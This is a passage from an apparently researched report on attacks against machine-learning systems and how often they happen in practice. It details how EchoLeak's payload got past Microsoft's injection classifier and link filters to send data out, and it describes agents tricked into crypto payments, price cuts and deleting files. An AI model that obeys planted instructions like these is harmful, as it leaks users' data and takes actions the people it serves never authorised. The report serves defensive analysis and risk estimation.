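where r is the chance that the assistant retrieves the text, f that the model follows it, a that the assistant has the necessary authority and c that a channel is open, each given that the earlier conditions hold.

An attacker who wants an action instead of information does not need the channel. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that rates security alerts for an organisation's staff. An attacker plants text where the assistant will look things up, and the text leads it to downgrade a serious incident, so no analyst sees the incident. At the payments company, a customer who disputes a genuine purchase could plant a sentence that makes the model's summary of the dispute more favourable to the customer. If the analyst believes the summary, the purchase enters the next training set labelled "fraud".

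### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that all four conditions could hold in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker cannot query Copilot, has no inside access and can only send content to an employee, who uses Copilot at least occasionally.

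*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the team met each condition. One long email covered many subjects that employees ask about, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the team worded theirs as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI. Copilot already had authority to read the employee's data. The channel was the browser, which automatically requests any image in an answer and can send data out in the image's address. Microsoft removed outside links from answers and allowed images only from approved addresses, but the link filter missed some ways of writing a link, and an approved Microsoft service would pass requests on to other addresses.

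According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an employee only had to ask Copilot about something the attacker's email mentioned. They didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Nobody has reported a criminal use of EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw before it affected customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft's advisory, no one had exploited it. Aim Security knew of no victims either. These statements are probably right, but outsiders can't check them. The planted email told Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have seen at most a broken image. The best evidence of a theft would have been in Microsoft's logs. About four months passed between the discovery and the full fix in May.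 Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product, not that a real attacker used it.

Researchers have kept finding such flaws. The security company Varonis found two more in Copilot that relied on a crafted link, and Microsoft has patched both, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* and *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (both 2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. These demonstrations are good evidence that the flaws are common, but they don't show how often criminals use them.

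### What attackers have done

The clearest unauthorised use of prompt injection in 2025 or 2026 affected Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Its developers used a language model to sort problem reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could post. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) found that this model ran with broad privileges. Between 21 December and 9 February, an attacker could have used an instruction planted in a report to reach the credentials Cline's developers use to publish new versions. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested this only on a copy of the project.

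Someone else attacked the real Cline project. On 17 February, an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program was available for about eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026). It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

The attacker's motive is unclear. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan made it public. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft of the credentials to 27 January, before Khan's disclosure. If that is right, the attacker held a working credential for three weeks, and removing the sorting model on 9 February came too late. The same report notes that the package contained no malware and describes the evidence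 as consistent with a researcher's demonstration. Installing software on strangers' computers is an attack whatever the motive, but the Cline incident is weak evidence that criminals profit from prompt injection.

Ordinary businesses also plant instructions for AI assistants. In 60 days, Microsoft found 50 examples from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The instructions were to remember the company as a trusted source. They reached the user's assistant only if the user clicked, and their effect varied between assistants and over time.

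Evidence of criminal interest comes mainly from searches of the public web. In a study described in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google scanned an archive of two to three billion pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting number, we can't tell much from this about the size of the problem. Google explains that most of what such a scan detects is educational text about prompt injection. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the researchers saw few advanced attacks of the kind that others had published in 2025. But the study left out social media, and a scan of web pages can't find instructions in private email, such as those used in EchoLeak.

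Some attempts are plainly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for paying someone $5,000. Another company, Zscaler, found sites that requested small cryptocurrency payments from AI agents. Zscaler let 26 models visit one of these sites in a test environment, and four paid. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's wallet had received some money but never the amount the site requested, so there is no confirmed victim.

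### The attacker in GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried to define a realistic attacker of this kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write prompt injections and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. Their attacker can alter one tool response, such as a single search result or email, or a few ordinary files. It cannot alter privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It can send the target model a limited number of queries and see the answers.

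The attacker also gets information that an outsider might lack. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. After a query, it sometimes sees the full record of the run, and often the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. The table shows whether two kinds of outsider could meet these assumptions.

| GPT-Red's assumption | Someone who emails an assistant's user | Someone who posts to an open-source project that uses a sorting model |
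|---|---|---|
| Controls one text that the model reads | Yes, if the assistant retrieves the email | Yes, if the model reads every new post |
| Can query the target model | Often, by buying access to the same model, but without the company's instructions and filters | Often, and may be able to copy the project's set-up too |
| Sees the user's message | No, but can guess common requests | Yes, if the project publishes the model's instructions |
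| Sees the full record of the run | Only in the attacker's own imitation of the system | In an imitation, or in the project's logs if these are public |
| Sees token probabilities | Rarely, unless the model's weights are public | Rarely, unless the model's weights are public |

The threat model is therefore fairly realistic for an attack on an open project like Cline and generous for an attack on a private assistant. It is also generous in a way the table doesn't show, because Wallace and colleagues insert the finished attack where the target is certain to read it. This amounts to setting r to 1, whereas the EchoLeak team had to work to get their attack read.

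One of their tests came closer to an outsider's position. The target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked to customers through a messaging service. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. As with transfer attacks on image classifiers, practising on an imitation was enough, but a stranger would first have to learn enough about the system to build the simulation.

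The threat model may underestimate attackers by assuming that outsiders can never write to files such as AGENTS.md. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security firm Forever Security claims to have found a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's downloads folder, where a website can put a file without a click. The firm stopped the attack before it did much damage but could not establish how the file got there. This is one firm's account, but it is reason enough not to rely on that assumption.

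GPT-5.6 did well against this attacker. In an exercise based on a 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on average. OpenAI had switched off the protections around the model, so the rate against a finished product should be lower. On attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, including their strongest attacks, the model's rate of resisting ranged from just over 50% to 89%. It withstood every attack that people had written for the competition, but Nasr and colleagues' work on adaptive attacks is a reason not to rely on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI tested its own model with its own attacker, so independent tests might give different figures.

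### Limits that work when the model is fooled

Neither Google nor Microsoft expects to stop every injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem to solve once and move on from. In its guidance, Microsoft advises designers to assume injection is inevitable. In its 2025 account, Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails.

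The formula for P shows why removing the assistant's authority or its channel out protects more than making the model less likely to follow malicious text. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees, the assistant retrieves the message for 30% of them, and the model follows it 4% of the time. If authority and a channel are always available, the attack succeeds against 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.04 = 12 employees on average. A better model that follows the message only 1% of the time still leaves three, and one may be enough if those employees can all open the same documents. If the assistant has no authority over those documents, or no channel out, then a or c is zero and the attack fails, however persuasive the text.

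Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Companies often buy an assistant to read untrusted text, so they can seldom remove that part. Their remaining options are to remove the assistant's access to private data or its ability to send data out.

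A company could limit permissions by letting an assistant that summarises outside email access only that email. Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar separation and accept that the assistant may then miss relevant information. Cline's sorting model only needed to read and label reports, so it did not need to run where it could affect the publishing of new versions.

Products also limit channels. According to ITmedia's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威*, OpenAI warns users when ChatGPT is about to open an unverified address, and the code editor VS Code asks for confirmation before it fetches an unknown one. These messages protect only users who read them, and someone who answers fifty a day may stop reading them.

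EchoLeak shows that deterministic defences can fail. The link filter and the list of approved addresses were both fixed rules, and both had gaps. Some channels are also hard to recognise. Microsoft points out that if an outsider can observe whether an assistant has used a tool, each observation can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit code. Closing the obvious channels still helps, because it forces an attacker to use slow ones like this, which give the company more time to notice.

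Closing channels does nothing against an attacker who wants files deleted or an alert downgraded. Only limits on authority help there, such as requiring an analyst to approve any lower rating the assistant suggests. If the payments company's model can read one dispute at a time and write a summary, but cannot search, send email or decide the outcome, a planted sentence can at worst mislead the analyst who reads the summary. The analyst can guard against that by reading the dispute itself when a lot of money is at stake.

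## What the record of real incidents can and cannot show

Few accounts of criminals attacking a machine-learning model have become public. Nobody has reported a criminal use of EchoLeak, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison an image dataset. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may seldom notice them. To tell which, a company needs to know which attacks become public and how often.

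### Eight "real-world" attacks

Raff and colleagues call an attack real-world if it happened outside academic research, was unwanted by the target organisation, and was intended to cause harm. They started with the case studies in MITRE ATLAS and dropped any that no other source described in detail, as well as any in which people fooled the system without computed attacks. They then added well-known papers that claimed to describe practical attacks, for a total of eight examples.

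One of the cases Raff and colleagues dropped was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter until users taught it to post racist messages. They describe this as poisoning, and it embarrassed Microsoft. Since most known attackers use crude methods, excluding attacks done by hand probably excludes many real ones.

They give six reasons to doubt that an attack is a real-world threat. The attacker may have an easier way to get the same result, or may not get what they want. The defender may be able to prevent most of the harm without machine learning. Academics may have tested the attack only on prepared data, or tested it realistically but without malice. Or an outsider may have reported a flaw to the owner, who then dealt with it, but no one confirmed that a criminal had used it.

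| Example | What happened | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Added strings made malware look harmless | Reported flaw |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Attackers practised on a copy of the model | Goal not met; reported flaw |
| Facial recognition service | A wrongly configured server exposed training data and code | Reported flaw |
| Translation service | Researchers copied the model for one language pair | Goal not met; prepared data; no malice |
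| Printed patch on a hat | The patch hid the wearer from face recognition | Easier way; goal not met; prepared data |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made the system accept the wrong person | Goal not met; other defences; prepared data |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass face checks on invoices | Other defences |
| Bing search results | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results | None |

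Only the last two cases involved people outside research acting for gain, and Microsoft denied copying the results in the way Google described. The tax fraud brought in $77 million. Raff and colleagues doubt that case because fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the harm. That is a good reason not to buy a robust model, but the attack still happened, so their objection is more useful for choosing a defence than for counting attacks.

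### Cylance and Proofpoint

Cylance's antivirus product combined a machine-learning detector with a list of features of harmless programs, which it used to avoid false alarms. Patel and colleagues credit the security company Skylight with showing that altered files could evade malware detection. Anyone could install the product at home, so the attackers could take it apart and find the list. They then added strings from the list to malicious files, which the product rated harmless.

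A simple detector shows why this works. Let xᵢ be 1 if a file contains string i and 0 otherwise, and let the detector block the file if

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

is above zero. Suppose the malicious code contributes 12 points and each harmless-looking string has a weight of −2. An attacker who adds seven such strings lowers the score to −2 without touching the malicious code or computing a gradient. Raff and colleagues point out that spammers' "good word" attack, which researchers described in 2005, works the same way.

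One defence is to allow no negative weights. Adding a string to a file then cannot lower its score, so the attacker has to remove or disguise the malicious code itself. But nothing can count in a file's favour either, so the detector will probably raise more false alarms. Raff and colleagues write that a defence by Fleshman and colleagues, who worked on non-negative networks, has been effective against malware for several years, and they consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in the Cylance case.

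The people who evaded Proofpoint's email filter did not have its code. They built a copycat model from the metadata that the filter added to emails, then used it to work out which emails the filter would let through. Raff and colleagues list this as a grey-box attack that outsiders reported to the company. They think it needed no particular remedy because the attackers had not tested the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system. They cite Proofpoint's own response for this, so the claim that the whole system would have stopped the attack comes from the company, which had a strong interest in making it.

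Both attacks succeeded against commercial products using access that many customers have, so they are good evidence that a criminal could have done the same. They don't show whether one did, because a criminal who found either flaw would have had a strong reason to keep it secret.

### Newer cases in the catalogue

The catalogue has grown quickly since Raff and colleagues used it. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025, and there were more than 60 by July 2026. Part of this growth comes from better reporting, because MITRE has made cases easier to submit, as Cunningham and Dotter explain.

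MITRE ATLAS (2026) labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise". Of the 38 cases numbered 28 to 65, which MITRE added between April 2025 and July 2026, 27 are exercises and 11 are incidents. The table lists the incidents.

| Incident | What the attacker did | Tried to fool or copy a model? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Altered company logos | Yes | Fooled one model, but other components flagged the pages |
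| Stolen cloud accounts, 2024 | Sold access to language models | No | Could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Sold a tool for faking identity documents and selfie videos | Yes | No named victim |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Used stolen accounts and got round a model's safeguards | Yes | Users made prohibited images |
| Hugging Face models, 2025 | Hid malware in model files | No | Hugging Face removed the files |
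| Skynet, 2025 | Put a prompt injection in malware to mislead models that inspect it | Yes | Failed on the models tested |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Had a language model write commands for malware | No | Targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector |
| SesameOp, 2025 | Sent commands to malware through OpenAI's service | No | Intruder stayed in the system for months |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Added code telling an AI agent to delete files | No | A programming error stopped it |
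| Postmark, 2025 | Published a package that copied users' emails | No | Attacker received the emails |
| Claude, 2026 | Trained rival models on its answers | Yes | Over 16 million exchanges, by Anthropic's count |

In six of the eleven entries, the attacker used a model or the software around it without trying to fool or copy the model. Liaghati (2025), in *MITRE ATLAS*, similarly included attacks on the computers that host AI in her examples of recent malicious attacks. The clearest successes among the other five entries are Storm-2139 and the copying of Claude. In both, the attackers used accounts they should not have had. None of the entries describes poisoned training data or membership inference.

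Prompt injection features in about two-thirds of the 27 exercises, but Skynet is the only incident in which an attacker placed an injection in material for a model to read, and that injection failed. Researchers have an incentive to test new products this way and publish what they find. Criminals may not yet have found a profitable use for the method, or may be using it unnoticed. We can't tell from the catalogue which of these explains the difference, and its 38 cases omit even some public events, such as the attack on Cline.

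### What practitioners say they have met

A survey can record incidents that never became public. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a circumvention of an AI system at work, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. Eight of those 24 had seen more than four circumventions.

Most of the descriptions did not clearly concern attacks on models. Six were data breaches, four were ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine were too vague to classify. Only five participants, or 3.6% of the total, described evasion or poisoning. One of the three evasion cases involved job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them intentionally.

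One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who were hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. They needed no technical skill and already had the access that an outsider would struggle to get.

If the two vehicle cases were accidents, three participants (about 2%) had encountered an attack on a model. If the original five cases and all nine unclear descriptions were attacks, the figure would be 14, or 10%. Both figures cover only what participants noticed and chose to report. In answer to another question, one participant described users who tried different comments to learn what a spam detector would catch and then shared what they learned. This was effectively a query attack, but it is not among the five.

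Recruitment may have inflated the figures, because the researchers approached people in online communities, including one for a tool that tests models against attacks. People who had experienced an attack may also have been more willing to answer.

### Why the count can be too low or too high

An attack becomes a public case only if someone notices that something went wrong, recognises it as an attack on the model, and publishes it. At the payments company, a thief who fools the detector leaves the same evidence as one who gets lucky, a payment that the cardholder later disputes. The company refunds the cardholder and records ordinary fraud, and nobody has a reason to ask whether the thief had practised on a substitute model.

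Even people who know about machine learning may classify an attack as an accident. In the 2022 survey, six participants considered evasion relevant but said it was not a security problem. One of them suggested that it might be overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. Companies also have little to gain from publicity. Many countries require them to report leaks of personal data, but a fraudulent payment that gets past a detector doesn't leak any personal data. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) announced a website for sharing AI incidents, which makes reporting easier but cannot help with attacks that nobody has recognised.

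Other practices make the count too high. Patel and colleagues call the exposure of Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, a breach and list it among incidents. Researchers at the security company SpiderSilk had found the misconfigured server, and Raff and colleagues write only that the exposure could have allowed white-box attacks if someone had exploited it earlier. The case would fit in a count of breaches but not in one of known criminal attacks on models.

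Patel and colleagues set out to count the threats people had observed in practice, but they accept both incidents and red-team exercises as evidence that a technique applies. MITRE's levels of evidence separate the two, but they do not measure how often anyone uses a technique. MITRE gives its highest level, "realized", to acquiring public datasets and models, a technique that only prepares for an attack. A high share of "realized" techniques would therefore not mean that attacks on models are common.

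An "incident" does not always have a victim. Skynet, for example, was an unfinished prototype that someone uploaded to a scanning service. A single case can also cover several campaigns, as when MITRE counts three companies' campaigns against Claude as one.

### What zero known cases can tell a defender

Suppose attacks on a company's model happen independently, at an average rate of λ a year, and the company recognises each one with probability d. The chance that it recognises none in a year is

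P(0) = e^(−λd).

If a company faces an average of λ attacks on its model a year, occurring independently at a constant rate, and has a probability d of detecting and recognising each one, the chance of a year with no known attack is e^(−λd). This chance falls to 5% when λd is about 3. After a year with no known attack, the company can therefore be about 95% confident that λ is below 3/d. With perfect detection, the limit is three attacks a year. If the company notices a fifth of attacks and recognises a quarter of those as attacks on the model, d is 0.05 and the limit is 60 a year.

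An outsider who relies on public reports learns less about that company. If the company publishes one in ten of the attacks it recognises, d falls to 0.005 and the limit rises to 600. Suppose the company and the outsider both start out thinking that two attacks a year and 40 attacks a year are equally likely. After a year with no recognised attack, the company should put the probability of the lower rate at about 87%. After a year with no published attack, the outsider should put it at about 55%, only slightly above the initial 50%.

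An absence of published cases is stronger evidence when it covers a whole industry. If 1,000 similar companies each have a d of 0.005 and none publishes a case in a year, the average is probably below 0.6 attacks per company. This inference can work when d is small, but it fails when d is zero. If all the companies keep the same kinds of logs and none can detect a certain attack, including more companies provides no further information. Membership inference may be close to this case, since its queries can look like any others.

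Crude attacks are also easier to detect than skilled ones. A thief who has fifty payments refused is easier to notice than one who sends a single payment prepared on a good substitute model. The known cases will therefore overrepresent crude attacks, and their crudeness is weak evidence that skilled attacks don't happen.

The payments company can still estimate an upper limit on the damage from evasion without identifying the method. If cardholders dispute €200,000 of payments in a month and the company assumes that they report nearly all fraud, successful evasion cannot have cost much more than that in refunds. Theft of the model produces no disputes, so the company has no such check on it. To learn more about the attacks, it could have analysts examine a random sample of disputed payments for signs of practice, such as a series of similar attempts before the one that succeeded. This would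 raise d, so a later year without known attacks would be stronger evidence that attacks are rare.

### When an attack needs less skill

These are past rates, and AI systems could change future ones by doing work that used to require an expert. Some attackers already use AI. The operators of the LAMEHUG malware, whom Ukrainian authorities linked to the Russian state-backed group APT28, used a language model to write commands to run on infected computers. In October 2026, MITRE also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions.

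These cases involve breaking into networks, and the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 cyber evaluations also measure network intrusion, not attacks on models. An AI system that gets better at intrusion will not necessarily get better at making a stolen-card payment look legitimate. Better intrusion could still make attacks on models more common, because an intruder who reaches the model registry has the weights and no longer needs to send queries.

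Buying a tool also removes the need for skill. ProKYC's customers don't have to know how to make a deepfake, and different people in Storm-2139 developed, supplied and used its tools. But free software for computing evasion attacks, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, was available for years before AI assistants could write such code, and no wave of attacks is known to have followed, so lack of skill may not have been the main obstacle. An attacker with good software still needs access to the model and a reason to choose evasion over an easier attack.

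AI assistance also reduces some costs more than others. Suppose an attack on the payments company takes twelve days of work at €300 a day and uses up 500 accounts at €2 each. The attack costs €4,600, so if each successful payment brings in €50, the thief needs 92 to break even. If an AI system does nine-tenths of the work, labour falls to €360 but the accounts still cost €1,000, so the thief needs 28.

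The company can raise the price of each attempt, even though it cannot make the thief's labour expensive again. If stricter identity checks increase the cost of an account to €10, the attack costs €5,360 even with the AI system's help, and the thief needs 108 payments to cover this. The stricter checks help less if AI systems also find attacks that need fewer attempts, or learn to pass the checks. The company should therefore repeat the calculation when better tools appear, even if it has recorded no attacks.
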